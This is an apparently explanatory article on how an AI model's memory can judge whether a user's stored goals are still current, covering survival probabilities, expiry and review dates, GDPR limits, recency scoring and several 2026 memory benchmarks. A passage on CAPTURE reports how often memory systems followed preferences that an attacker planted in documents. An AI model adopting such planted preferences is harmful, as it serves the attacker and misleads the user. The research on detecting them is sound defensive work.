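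The events were also fairly ordinary, since an experience that someone plans for the next two weeks will rarely be a birth, a redundancy or a torn ligament. The surveys asked about other significant life events too, but the 17.5% covers only planned ones. Participants chose the six preferences because they thought the event might affect them, so the rate doesn't apply to preferences in general. Looking forward to an event may also raise the first rating. Someone excited about her first climbing lesson might give climbing a 7 beforehand and a 4 afterwards, even though 4 is closer to what she would have said a month earlier.

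The sample was narrow too. Nearly all participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who label data for a living may answer a long survey more carefully than most people, or just faster.

At nearly every survey, participants also predicted how they would rate their preferences in each later one. Li and colleagues point out that the data allow a direct test of projection bias, which here would mean underestimating how much everyday preferences change over weeks. They don't report how the predictions compared with the later ratings.

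### A month of social media

Ratings depend on what people say about themselves. Records of what people do avoid this problem but have others. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of AI assistants built from more than a million social-media engagements by 200 users over 30 days. A model inferred the users' preferences from actions such as liking, commenting on or lingering over a post, and the researchers separated lasting interests from short-term ones, such as an interest in a city before a trip.

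A month is long enough to see some short-term interests end, but much too short to measure how long the others last. Even if half of all preferences ended within a year, only about 6% would end in any one month, and an interest someone had neglected for three weeks would be hard to tell from one they had lost.

The way the researchers selected preferences also favours stable ones. An explicit action such as a like adds one point to a preference, and an implicit one such as lingering adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term interest needs only 3. A topic that someone tires of after a few days will seldom have enough points to count as a long-term preference.

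The 200 users are also artificial. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten real people with similar interests and draws each user from the pool. If such a user seems to lose interest in baking and take up running, the baking may have come from one person and the running from another. This matters less for testing a model, which only has to follow the history it gets, but it means the data can't show how fast one person's interests change.

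### Turning a rate into a survival probability

To apply rates of change to stored goals, a designer can use them to estimate a survival probability. This is the chance that a goal saved some time ago still holds, before counting anything the user has since said about it. The simplest model assumes that goals of a given kind end at a constant rate, λ. However old the goals are, the same proportion of those remaining then ends each month. After *t* months, the survival probability is

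S(t) = exp(−λt)

The half-life is the time after which half of the goals of that kind no longer hold. Setting S(t) to ½ gives

half-life = ln 2 / λ

Suppose that goals like entry (B), saving for a house deposit by eating out less, have a half-life of 12 months, and that preferences like entry (C), eating no meat, have one of 120 months. Both half-lives are assumptions. They give rates of 0.058 and 0.0058 per month. The assistant saved both entries in January, so in December they are 11 months old, and S(11) is 0.53 for (B) and 0.94 for (C). Although the entries have the same date, the savings goal has only about an even chance of still being current, while the user very probably still eats no meat.

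The Finnish study offers a rough check on the 12-month half-life. If 33% of work goals survive for 24 months, their half-life is about 15 months. It ranges by kind of goal from about 10 months for job security and well-being to 21 for competence. These half-lives may be too short because the survey asked only for the most important goal, but coincidental matches lengthen them. Saving for a house is also not a work goal, so the study supports only a half-life of roughly a year or two, rather than a few weeks or ten years. There is no similar check on the 120 months for (C).

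Short studies can give implausibly low half-lives if a designer treats every change as permanent. In the events that Li and colleagues counted, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved, so across all 470 events at least 0.175 × 2.61 / 6, or 7.6%, of the ratings moved by three points or more in two weeks. If that happened every two weeks and every change lasted, the half-life would be about four months. Few people change their minds about spicy food or crowds that often, so many of the ratings probably moved back later. The participants rated the same preferences again in later surveys, so the published data could show how many moved back.

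A constant rate is also wrong when the goals in a category differ in how long they last. Suppose half of all savings goals are whims with a half-life of 3 months, and half are serious plans with a half-life of 36 months. After 11 months, 8% of the whims and 81% of the plans survive. About nine in ten of the surviving goals are then serious plans, so surviving goals end at a much lower rate than new ones. If the user confirms (B) after 11 months, it is probably more likely to last another 11 months than it was to last the first 11.

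A half-life is the wrong model for some goals. Entry (A) is about a race on 18 October 2026, so the chance that it is still a training goal drops to zero on that date, however high it was the day before. Entry (D), the wish for blunt criticism of drafts, depends mainly on how far the novel has got. If the book takes three years, the wish may last that long and then end within a week.

### Adding a jump for a life event

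The constant rate is most clearly wrong after a life event. It is an average over many users, including some who lost a job or had a child and others whose lives stayed the same. It therefore overestimates the chance that goals have changed for a user who has had a quiet year, and underestimates it for one who has just torn a ligament.

A designer can correct this by letting the survival probability drop at once when an event happens. Let *r* be the share of goals of this kind that survive such an event. Then, after the event,

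S(t) = exp(−λ<sub>0</sub>t) × r

If there are several events, each contributes its own *r*, and the designer multiplies them together. The background rate λ<sub>0</sub> covers only goals that end for other reasons. It has to be lower than the original λ, which already includes the goals that life events end. Otherwise the model counts those endings twice. If events happen at an average rate of ν per month, the two rates are related by

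λ = λ<sub>0</sub> + ν(1 − r)

As an example for (B), suppose that people experience an event serious enough to affect a savings goal once every two years on average, and that 60% of savings goals survive it. Both numbers are invented. Then ν is 1/24, *r* is 0.6, and λ<sub>0</sub> is 0.041 instead of 0.058. After 11 months, the survival probability is 0.64 for a user who has had no such event and 0.38 for a user who has had one. The original 0.53 is the average over all users.

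An assistant knows only about the events that users mention. If they mention half of them, a user who hasn't mentioned any may still have had one, and the probability that her goal has survived is about 0.58, instead of the 0.64 it would be if users mentioned every event. Silence is therefore weaker evidence that a goal has survived when the user talks to her assistant only about spreadsheets than when she tells it about her life.

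The assistant should use a different *r* for each entry, even when the event is the same. Suppose that (A) had a survival probability of 0.80 just before the user's injury in August, and that one runner in twenty could still run a marathon about ten weeks after such an injury. Then *r* is 0.05, and the probability falls to 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.04, long before the race date passes. For (B), *r* might be 0.9, since an injury can make someone lose part of her income but usually doesn't. For (C) and (D), it should be close to 1. Using one value for all four entries would lead the assistant either to keep the marathon or to remove a diet unrelated to her knee.

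The research gives little help in choosing these values. For preferences that the user thought an ordinary planned event might affect, *r* would be about 0.92, based on the 7.6% of ratings that moved. Noise biases this estimate downward, but it may also be biased upward because the 7.6% excludes events after which only one rating moved, or all six. For a birth, the Wehner study suggests a value close to 1 for broad aims such as achievement, but it didn't measure specific plans. For redundancies, divorces and serious injuries, a designer would have to start from a guess and correct it as users confirm or drop their goals.

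A single drop also assumes that an event has its whole effect at once. Someone who has just had a baby may keep her plan for an evening course for several months before she admits it won't happen. A designer could allow for this with a smaller drop followed by a few months of faster decline. The drop should start on the date of the event, which can be well before the user mentions it. If she says in December that she lost her job in September, the assistant has been relying on her old savings goal for three months.

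## Recording a goal with its date, source and expiry condition

To estimate how likely it is that a user still has a goal, an assistant needs to know when she stated it, what kind of goal it is and what has happened to her since. The saved memories that Rehberger printed from ChatGPT each had a date and a sentence, which give the entry's age but little else that would help with the estimate.

### What to save with a goal

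Suppose the user wrote on 12 January 2026, "We're trying to eat out less so we can get a deposit together." A fuller version of entry (B) might look like this.

| Field | Entry (B) |
|---|---|
| User's words | "We're trying to eat out less so we can get a deposit together" |
| Date said | 12 January 2026 |
| Period covered | From January 2026 or earlier, no end given |
| Stated or inferred | Stated |
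| Scope | Everyday meals (inferred, since she didn't mention special occasions) |
| Depends on | She still wants to buy a house and still needs the money |
| Ends when | She buys, stops looking or finds another way to save |
| Last confirmed | 12 January 2026 |
| Review date | Mid-July 2026 |

If the record quotes the user, anyone can check whether the assistant understood her. The ChatGPT user who asked for cheap meals and got a standing goal about his diet could have spotted the mistake if the entry had quoted him. *Time and Space* (2026), a paper on memory for personal assistants, describes a system that attaches the source passage to every fact. If the user deletes the original conversation, she presumably wants the quotation gone too, so the assistant should delete it, and probably the whole entry unless she chooses to keep it.

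The scope field would have prevented the bad advice about her father's seventieth birthday, because a goal about everyday meals doesn't cover a birthday. For (D), the scope might be "structural comments on drafts of this novel", which doesn't cover checking for typos.

Recording what a goal depends on helps when the user mentions a change but not the goals it affects. Entry (A) depends on her being able to run. If the assistant records this in January, it can connect her torn ligament in August to the race even if she doesn't mention the race. Nobody can list everything that might make her miss a marathon, but injury is an obvious possibility. StateMem, one of the systems that *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) reviews, tracks dependencies between stored states.

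The record needs separate dates for when the user last confirmed a goal and when the assistant last used it. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, scores a fact's recency by its last use, so that the score doesn't drop while the fact remains useful. Scoring a stored goal this way could badly mislead the assistant. Every time it suggested cooking at home, (B) would look more recent, although the user had said nothing about it since January.

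### Two timelines

A date next to a goal can mean the day the user mentioned it or the day it began. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, notes that multi-session conversations contain many expressions such as "last Friday", which make sense only with the date of the message. "My race is in nine months" also needs that date.

Bitemporal databases keep two separate timelines. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines valid time as when something was true in the world, and transaction time as when the system stored or changed it. Each is a period that includes its start and excludes its end, and a blank end means the period is still open.

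*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory service that keeps four dates for every fact, two on each of two timelines. Suppose the user says in December that she gave up on the marathon when she tore her ligament in August. Zep could then date entry (A) as follows.

| Date | Timeline | Entry (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid from | The user's life | January 2026 |
| Created | The system's records | January 2026 |
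| Invalid from | The user's life | August 2026 |
| Expired | The system's records | December 2026 |

The assistant was working from a stale goal between August and December. A designer also needs the dates on the user's timeline to estimate half-lives, because the marathon goal appears to have lasted eleven months on the system's timeline instead of seven. Half-lives based on the system's dates would be too long.

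Zep has a language model compare each new fact with related stored facts. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep marks the old one as ending on the date the new one became true, and keeps it as history. *ElephantBroker* ends the old fact on the date the new one reached the system, which here would be December. Zep's rule is better for goals, because users often mention changes late. But both rules work only when a new fact replaces or contradicts the old one, and a user who says "I've torn a ligament" hasn't mentioned the marathon.

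An end date is useful only if the system acts on it. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches its memory. Its search can therefore return an ended goal, leaving the model to interpret the date range beside it. *STALE* found that models sometimes identify a memory as outdated and still use it, so it is safer to filter out ended goals before the model sees them. *ElephantBroker* can do this by selecting only links that were valid at the time of the question.

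### Recording the change itself

With two dated facts side by side, the model still has to work out that one replaced the other, and why. *TRANSMEM* (2026) saves the change as a record of its own:

z = (s⁻, s⁺, r, g, t<sub>valid</sub>)

Here s⁻ is the old state, s⁺ the new one, r the type of change, g the reason for it, and t<sub>valid</sub> the date from which the new state holds. In one example, a user who found crafting tedious comes to value it as therapeutic and creative after joining a craft group. The system looks for messages that fit a known topic but contain something new. Once it has five, a model compares them with up to ten earlier facts and records any changes. Waiting for five messages reduces false alarms from a single odd remark, but delays recording a real change.

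The researchers tested *TRANSMEM* on an earlier version of PersonaMem, with multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences change. It beat the other memory systems overall by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the history. On the longer histories, removing the change records lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Questions about what the user wants now matter most for stale goals, and on these the change records added 3.6 points with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger. With the larger model, Zep still answered slightly more of these questions correctly (70.5% against 69.2% for *TRANSMEM*), but the difference could easily be chance. *TRANSMEM* did much better at applying preferences to a new situation (73.7% against 51.5%).

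A designer would have to change this format to record goals that end without being replaced. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 197 of 200 change records as valid. As its instructions required, it rejected the other three, which all described someone who had dropped a preference without taking up another, such as a user who stopped learning first aid because of stress and anxiety. But the assistant needs to know about (A) in August that she stopped and nothing has replaced it, so the format should allow the new state to be empty. The instructions for finding changes also exclude simple refinements, so a move from "get fit" to "swim two kilometres twice a week" could go unrecorded.

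### Dates, events and review dates

A calendar date is the simplest expiry condition because the assistant can check it without a model or an estimate. Entry (A) can expire at the end of 18 October 2026. If the user postpones the race, the assistant needs the new date, but even without it, the assistant can stop relying on the old one after 18 October.

Entry (D) should expire when the user finishes the novel. The user may never announce this, but a request for help with a letter to literary agents would be a strong hint. Since the assistant can miss this event, (D) should also have a review date.

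For (B) and (C), which have no obvious date or event, the designer can choose a confidence threshold, θ, and schedule a review for when the survival probability falls to it. Setting exp(−λt*) equal to θ gives

t* = −ln θ / λ

With the assumed half-lives of 12 months for (B) and 120 months for (C), the review dates are as follows.

| Threshold θ | Review of (B) after | Review of (C) after |
|---|---|---|
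| 0.9 | 1.8 months | 18 months |
| 0.7 | 6.2 months | 62 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 120 months |

At a threshold of 0.7, the assistant would review the savings goal in July 2026 and the diet in March 2031. These dates are only as exact as the half-lives. If savings goals have a half-life of two years instead of one, the assistant should review this one after a year.

The threshold θ is the chance that a goal still holds on the day of the review, when the risk that it is stale is highest. Averaged over the period before the review, the share of such goals that would be stale is 1 − (1 − θ) / (−ln θ), or 16% at a threshold of 0.7. This average is the same for (B) and (C), but with (C) the assistant would run the risk for five years.

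An inferred goal should come up for review sooner, because it may have been wrong from the start. If there is only an 80% chance that the assistant understood the user correctly, the formula becomes t* = ln(0.8 / θ) / λ, and (B) is due for review after 2.3 months instead of 6.2. This works only if the confidence figures vary, unlike the tags that Rehberger saw in ChatGPT's profile.

A life event can also bring a review forward. Without one, the lower background rate of 0.041 per month puts the review of (B) in early October. But if nine in ten savings goals survive a knee injury, the injury in August cuts the survival probability from 0.75 to about 0.68, which is below the threshold, so the review is due at once. When the user confirms a goal, the next interval starts that day and can be longer, because goals that have already lasted tend to be the serious ones.

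### What to do when a goal expires

A review date is a weak reason to delete a goal. If the review is set for when the probability that a goal still holds falls to 0.7, about seven in ten goals will still hold on that date, and an assistant that deleted them all would wrongly forget most of them. A date or event that ends the goal itself is a stronger reason to delete it.

| Action | What remains | Where it fits | Main risk |
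|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | Trivial entries, and any the user wants gone | The assistant can't recover a goal that returns |
| Archive as history | A past-tense entry with an end date | (A) after the race date, (D) after the novel | The model may treat it as current |
| Stop applying | The entry, unused until the subject comes up | (B) after its review date | The advice changes without the user knowing why |
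| Ask | The entry, with a new confirmation date or an end date | (C), where a wrong guess would be annoying | Interruptions and careless answers |

To archive (A), the assistant should change the wording as well as the status. "Planned to run a marathon on 18 October 2026" stays true whether or not she ran it, while "is training for a marathon" becomes false once she stops training. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* describes a system, A-TMA, that marks each memory as current, historical or part of a transition. The choice between these actions also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and asking works only if the assistant asks at a suitable time.

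### Accuracy and storage under the GDPR

The law limits how long a company can keep such an archive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person, including a stored goal that the user stated or the assistant inferred. Under the accuracy principle in Article 5, personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate given what it uses them for. If the assistant uses the entry "is training for a marathon" to plan the user's exercise, that entry is inaccurate after the injury. The past-tense version is still accurate as a record of what she planned.

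The storage-limitation principle, also in Article 5, lets a company keep data in a form that identifies someone only for as long as its purposes require. It sets no fixed period. Recital 39, which helps to interpret the regulation but isn't binding by itself, calls for time limits for erasure or for periodic review, and a review date on each goal would fit that well. The company would still need a reason to keep an archived goal, and the chance that it might be useful some day probably isn't enough. Avoiding another running plan that ignores the user's knee is a fairly good reason.

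Systems that never delete anything fit these rules less easily. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, deleting a memory closes its periods on both timelines but removes no version of it. This makes it possible to check what the assistant had on record in October, but it isn't erasure, which the GDPR entitles users to in many circumstances. The reason for a change can also be more sensitive than the goal. A torn ligament, for example, is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so it may be better to archive only the fact that circumstances changed.

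### A test of selective expiration

*Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) tests whether a system stops using facts once they expire. The paper defines selective expiration as abstaining when information is no longer valid, which in its test means answering "Unknown".

A language model generated 909 fictional users, with histories of about two to four years, and each fact about them has a set lifetime. The facts fall into five classes. Stable facts such as a profession last from 90 days to ten years, one-off plans such as a holiday from 15 to 90 days, and passing details such as today's lunch from 1 to 10 days. The other two classes are routines, which the user repeats, and contested facts, such as a current project, which the user revises. Some questions are asked before a fact expires and others after. The overall score weights the five classes equally.

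Their own system stores memories in a small add-on to the model's weights, with a lifetime for each storage location. On 15 users it hadn't seen, it scored 0.56, against 0.50 for a model of the same size that looked up dated notes. The results for a much larger model with notes are more relevant to assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. That model scored 0.53 when it managed the notes and guessed the lifetimes itself, and 0.82 when the researchers supplied the correct lifetimes and updates. It was much better at using an accurate record than at maintaining one itself.

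A goal's lifetime is hard to guess because the same words can mean different things. "I'm not eating meat" could describe a lifelong diet or an experiment for January. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh estimate that a fact's wording could explain at most 36% of the variation in how stable the facts in their data were. They had built differences between users into that data, so the figure may not apply to real people, but the problem surely does.

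An assistant that archives old facts would wrongly lose points on this test for recalling them correctly. In one example, a user has lunch with Sarah at a restaurant, and twelve days later the system is asked where they ate. The expected answer is "Unknown", although the restaurant hasn't changed. A better test for goals would ask both what the user is training for now and what she was training for last spring.

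### How expiry goes wrong

A single lifetime for all entries would make the assistant drop some goals too early and keep others too long. With a six-month lifetime, it would drop (C) in July, when (C) had a 97% chance of still holding, and (A) three months before the race. It would still be planning marathon training in 2031 if every entry lasted 62 months. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh imposed a single lifetime on the version of their system with ideal storage locations, its score fell from 0.60 to 0.48. It correctly withheld expired passing details only 9% of the time, down from 58%. Recall of stable facts rose from 33% to 55% because the system now forgot much less overall.

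The system also silently lost facts that should have lasted. Even with separate lifetimes, it recalled only 33% of stable facts while they were still valid. Memories shared storage locations, so a short-lived fact could overwrite the lifetime of a long-lived one. In a smaller analysis, the stable facts it failed to recall had gone an average of 537 days without being written again, compared with 19 days for those it recalled. Giving long-lived facts their own locations raised recall to 70% but required twice the storage.

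Merging notes can make an assistant lose a lasting restriction when a temporary goal expires. Suppose it combines "eats no meat" with "wants high-protein dinners this month" and sets the merged note to expire after a month. The record of the user's diet then expires with the dinner goal, and she finds out when she gets a recipe for chicken. She may have had no reason to mention the diet again, because the assistant had been following it. Restrictions such as diets and allergies should therefore keep their own expiry conditions, and an assistant shouldn't drop one without telling the user.

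Seasonal goals are hard to track because their survival probability can rise again. Someone who trains every spring may say nothing about running from October to February, and an assistant that assumes a constant rate of decay would treat the goal as nearly gone just before it returns. A record can handle this if it allows several valid periods and the assistant archives the goal instead of deleting it. The 909 invented users include 67 with seasonal habits, 30 who return to an abandoned habit and 26 with interests that lie dormant for six months, but the results are grouped by class of fact, so they don't show how often the systems lost a goal that later came back.

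An assistant could also let users choose the expiry date, including "never". Since people tend to underestimate how much they will change, they would probably choose "never" too often, especially for goals they feel strongly about that day. In January the user might choose it for both (C) and (D). The assistant can treat this as an instruction not to drop the entry unprompted, and still let her end it by saying plainly that she now eats chicken. If she also meant that she doesn't want to be asked about it, the assistant can mention the entry's age when using it: "I've kept this meat-free, as you asked in January 2026."

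## Giving older entries less weight

An assistant can give a goal less weight as it ages, instead of keeping it at full weight until its review date. Designers do this in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can rank an old entry lower when the assistant searches its memory, which makes the model less likely to see it. Or they can lower the confidence assigned to the entry, so that the model still sees it but relies on it less.

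An entry can be relevant but no longer true, like the marathon plan when the user asks about exercise in December. The entry about her diet is probably still accurate, but it is irrelevant when she asks for help with a spreadsheet.

### How recency scoring works

An assistant with hundreds of entries usually scores each one against the new question and gives the model only the few with the highest scores. A common score is

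score = w<sub>sim</sub> × similarity + w<sub>rec</sub> × exp(−λ × age)

Similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question. The two weights set how much each part counts, and λ sets how fast the recency part shrinks. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) credits ranking by relevance and recency to Park and colleagues' Generative Agents (2023), and forgetting curves, which imitate the way human memories fade, to Zhong and colleagues' MemoryBank (2024). According to *Learn to Memorize* (2025), Generative Agents adds a third part for how important a memory is.

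*AURA* (2026) gives settings for this kind of score: weights of 0.3 for similarity, 0.3 for recency and 0.4 for importance (a rating out of 10), and a λ of 0.01. If ages are in days, the recency part halves every 69 days. With these settings and invented ratings, an assistant might score the user's entries as follows on 12 December 2026.

| Question | Entry | Age in days | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Score |
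|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I stay active over the holidays? | (A) Training for a marathon | 334 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| | Tore a knee ligament | 120 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| What can I cook quickly tonight? | Bought an air fryer | 7 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| | Enjoyed a Thai curry | 20 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| | (C) Eats no meat | 334 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

The stale marathon goal still ranks well above the injury that ended it. The top two entries for the dinner question don't include the fact that the user eats no meat, so a model given only those two may suggest a chicken curry in the air fryer.

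Changing the weights won't fix both problems. The designer would have to more than triple the weight on recency to rank the injury above the marathon, and the diet would then fall even further behind the air fryer. Age also stops making a difference after a while, because it can lower an entry's score by at most 0.3 points. Entries from last January have already lost 0.29, so they score almost the same as entries from three years ago.

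A search that ignores the age of entries can hardly distinguish old ones from new ones. *StaleBench* (2026) points out that two versions of the same fact match a question about equally well, and found that search by similarity returned the outdated version 53% of the time. The old version can even match the question better. In one case from *STALE*, a user who had moved to Austin asked about Seattle neighbourhoods, and the old Seattle entry ranked first while the best evidence of the move ranked tenth.

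Sorting by date causes the opposite problem. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested several methods on 130 questions about facts that had changed. Ordinary retrieval answered 61.5% correctly and gave an outdated value for 36.1%. Putting the newest entries first cut outdated answers to 0.8%, but the system then attempted only 72 of the questions, and its accuracy over all 130 fell to 50.8%. It got about 92% of the attempted questions right, so accuracy probably fell mainly because newer entries on other subjects had pushed out the ones it needed. Using a language model to rerank the entries by recency didn't help, and 41.5% of answers were outdated. A memory that tracked the current state of each fact got 98.5% right and gave no outdated values. But that approach, like Zep's rule for ending old facts, needs a new value to replace the old one.

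Some designers switch off the age penalty in certain cases. *MEMTIER* (2026) halves an entry's recency score about every 14 days, but cancels the penalty when the entry strongly matches the user's question. This protects useful old entries. It would also cancel the penalty on the marathon goal whenever the user asked about running, which is when the stale goal does the most harm. And it might not protect the diet entry, because "What can I cook quickly tonight?" doesn't mention meat and so may not match the entry strongly enough.

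*Memory-QA* (2025) scores recency only when the question depends on it, as in "Where did I park last time?". This seems a better rule for stored goals too. The assistant needs the newest entry to answer a question about the user's latest draft, but for a question about dinner it needs every entry that limits what she eats, however old.

### Updating the belief in a goal

Unlike a ranking score, the survival probability measures how likely a goal is to still hold. For (B), saving for a deposit by eating out less, it was 0.53 after 11 months. That figure is based only on time, but the assistant can update it with Bayes' rule when the user says or does something relevant to the goal.

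Suppose she asks for a fine-dining recommendation in December. Assume that the probability of such a request in a given month is 0.2 if she still has the goal and 0.5 if she doesn't. Then

P(goal holds | request) = (0.53 × 0.2) / (0.53 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 0.5) = 0.31

Odds are often easier to work with. Before the request, the odds that she still has the goal are 0.53 to 0.47, or 1.13. The request multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which gives odds of 0.45, or a probability of 0.31. Only the ratio of the two assumed probabilities matters, so a designer doesn't need to know how often users ask for restaurants in general.

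The ratio depends on the details of the request. If the dinner is for her father's seventieth birthday, people who are saving might ask nearly as often as people who aren't, and with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.5, the belief falls only to 0.50. Even without a special occasion, people sometimes act against a goal they still have, so the assumed probability is 0.2, not zero. A second, unrelated request for an expensive restaurant would lower the belief from 0.31 to 0.15, but a follow-up question about the same dinner should leave it almost unchanged.

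The assistant should then answer differently depending on how much it believes each goal. Suppose the user asks, "Any ideas for dinner on Friday?"

| Belief | Entry | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | (C) Eats no meat | Suggest only dishes and places that suit a vegetarian, without comment |
| 0.53 | (B) Eating out less, before the fine-dining request | Suggest a meal to cook and an inexpensive restaurant |
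| 0.31 | (B) Eating out less, after the request | Suggest restaurants as for any other user, and don't bring up the deposit |

The assistant should still keep (B) at 0.31, because there is nearly a one-in-three chance that she is saving. The right answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the assistant thought there was a 0.31 chance that she was still allergic to nuts, it should leave nuts out of every recipe.

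The 0.53 already accounts for the 11 months, so an assistant that lowers its belief further because the entry "looks old" would wrongly count the same evidence twice.

### Different rates of decay in CAPTURE

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, built a system that lets its confidence in a stored preference decay. They wanted it to tell a real change of mind from a sarcastic remark, a temporary exception, or an instruction that an attacker has planted in a document. The confidence in an entry is

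confidence = c<sub>0</sub> × σ × exp(−γ(t − t<sub>0</sub>))

Here c<sub>0</sub> is the confidence when the system saved the entry, and σ is a factor between 0 and 1 that the system learns to derive from the conversation so far. The date t<sub>0</sub> is the last time new evidence supported the entry. A preference that the user repeated last week therefore counts as a week old, even if she first stated it a year ago.

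The rate γ depends on the entry's layer. It is 0.01 a day for stable preferences (a half-life of about 69 days), 0.1 a day for preferences tied to a project or subject (about 7 days), and 0.5 a day for goals for a single session (about 1.4 days).

These rates are much too fast for an assistant that someone uses for years. Hossain and colleagues chose them by trying a few values on simulated conversations in which no gap between two events was longer than 14 days. Over 14 days, an entry in the stable layer keeps 87% of its confidence, which seems reasonable. Over 334 days, it keeps 3.5%, so if the user mentioned her diet only in January, the entry would have almost no confidence left by December, while the assumed half-life of 120 months gives 0.94. The system might still retrieve the entry, because confidence makes up only 20% of its retrieval score and similarity makes up 55%. But then the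 confidence, which looks like a belief, is again being used to rank entries.

In the main test, the system handled 480 simulated conversations from 96 users. The win rate is how often a judge model chose the system's answers over those its underlying model gave without personalization, with ties counting as half a win.

| Method | Win rate | Followed genuine changes | Accepted false changes | Followed planted preferences |
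|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that favours recent entries | 63.8% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| StateMem, which replaces contradicted entries | 66.1% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| A model with the same training but no layers | 69.3% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 71.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Favouring recent entries followed genuine changes best, but only because it accepted almost anything new. It also accepted 41% of the false changes, which were jokes, typos and weak hints. Each of these could make an assistant wrongly drop a stored goal, such as (C) after the user joked that she would kill for a bacon sandwich.

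Most of CAPTURE's lead over the simpler methods seems to come from its training examples, since a model with the same training but no layers came close. Without the layers, though, the share of genuine changes that CAPTURE followed fell by 5.4 percentage points. When Hossain and colleagues let the system learn the three rates itself, all three moved towards 0.08 a day, a half-life of about nine days, and that share fell by 3.1 points.

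CAPTURE's lead was smaller on data from other sources. On HorizonBench, which simulates about six months of changing preferences, it scored 0.78 for revising its beliefs, against 0.79 for retrieval that favours recent entries. It did better at resolving contradictions (0.72 against 0.58). In a replay of 40 real people's conversations over two to three weeks, CAPTURE's win rate was 67.5%, against 60.5%. None of these tests includes a goal as old as (B).

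### Storing the evidence with the belief in HabitusMem

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, also treat memory as a set of beliefs about the user, but they write the beliefs in words. They describe the ideal update as

b<sub>t</sub>(z<sub>t</sub>) ∝ p(o<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>t</sub>) ∫ p(z<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>t−1</sub>) b<sub>t−1</sub>(z<sub>t−1</sub>) dz<sub>t−1</sub>

Here z<sub>t</sub> is what the user wants at interaction *t*, o<sub>t</sub> is what she says or does, and b<sub>t</sub> is the assistant's belief about z<sub>t</sub>. The integral carries the previous belief forward and allows for the chance that what she wants has changed since. For (B), the survival formula does this step and gives 0.53. The factor p(o<sub>t</sub> | z<sub>t</sub>) then brings in the new evidence. For the fine-dining request, its values are 0.2 and 0.5.

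HabitusMem uses a language model instead of calculating these probabilities. The model reads the user's history and her new question, then writes a short list of records for a second model, which answers the question. Each record has a claim, the evidence for it, its scope, and a status: active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted because the user asked the assistant to stop using it. After the fine-dining request, a record for (B) could cite both the message from January and the request from December. Its status would probably still be "active", since there is no status for a goal that the user may have dropped. The answering model would have to infer from the evidence that the goal is now doubtful.

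Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two answering models, Qwen and DeepSeek. On the 5,000 questions of PersonaMem-v2, Qwen got 53.7% right with HabitusMem, compared with 48.9% with the best of the other compact memories. Qwen got 56.9% right with the full history, which was about 60 times as long as HabitusMem's records. On VitaBench 2.0, a set of 771 shopping, delivery and travel tasks, Qwen's average reward was 0.33 with HabitusMem and 0.31 with the next-best compact memory.

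The evidence, scope and status fields account for only a little of this. When Lu and colleagues trained a version that wrote plain sentences without them, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek. Tailoring the records to the question mattered much more. Accuracy with Qwen fell to 40% when the model writing the records didn't see the question.

A small test with ten topics suggests that models follow the status field much better when a preference has been superseded than when it has been retracted. When a newer preference had superseded an old one, both answering models chose the right answer for nine of the ten topics. When the user had retracted a preference, Qwen was right once and DeepSeek twice, even though the records had marked the retraction correctly all ten times. Superseded preferences may be easier to handle because the model has a new preference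 to follow, while a retraction only rules out the old one.

If models ignore a clear label such as "retracted", they probably won't handle "31% likely to still hold" well either. It seems safer for the assistant's software to turn the number into an instruction before the model sees the entry. For (B), at 0.31, the instruction could be "Don't assume she is avoiding restaurants." (C), at 0.94, can go into the context as an ordinary preference.

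### Age, silence and differences between people

An entry's age is a weak sign that the user's goal has changed. Hossain and colleagues studied how well a rule could tell genuine changes in a user's preferences from changes planted by an attacker. They measured error by adding the share of planted changes that a rule accepts to the share of genuine changes that it rejects, so guessing gives a total of 1. They estimated that the best possible rule would have a total of about 0.66 if it knew only how long ago the old preference was last corroborated and which channel the new message came through. A model that read the whole history had a total of about 0.33. Spotting an attack is a different task from spotting a stale goal, but in both the assistant loses a lot of information if it reduces a history to a date and a source.

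A rule that favours recent text can lose information that still matters. In Lu and colleagues' tests on PersonaMem-v2, the writing model could read only part of each history, normally the beginning. When they gave most of the space to the latest messages instead, accuracy with Qwen fell by 3.1 points. This result depends on where the benchmark places its preferences, so it may not apply to real users.

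An assistant can also give too much weight to a user's silence. Suppose the user hasn't mentioned saving since January. If 30% of users who still have such a goal would have mentioned it by December, and 10% of those who dropped it would have said so, the silence multiplies the odds that she still has the goal by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. The belief in (B) falls from 0.53 to 0.47, which hardly changes the answer. For (C), the assistant may learn nothing from silence, since she has no reason to restate a diet that the assistant already takes into account.

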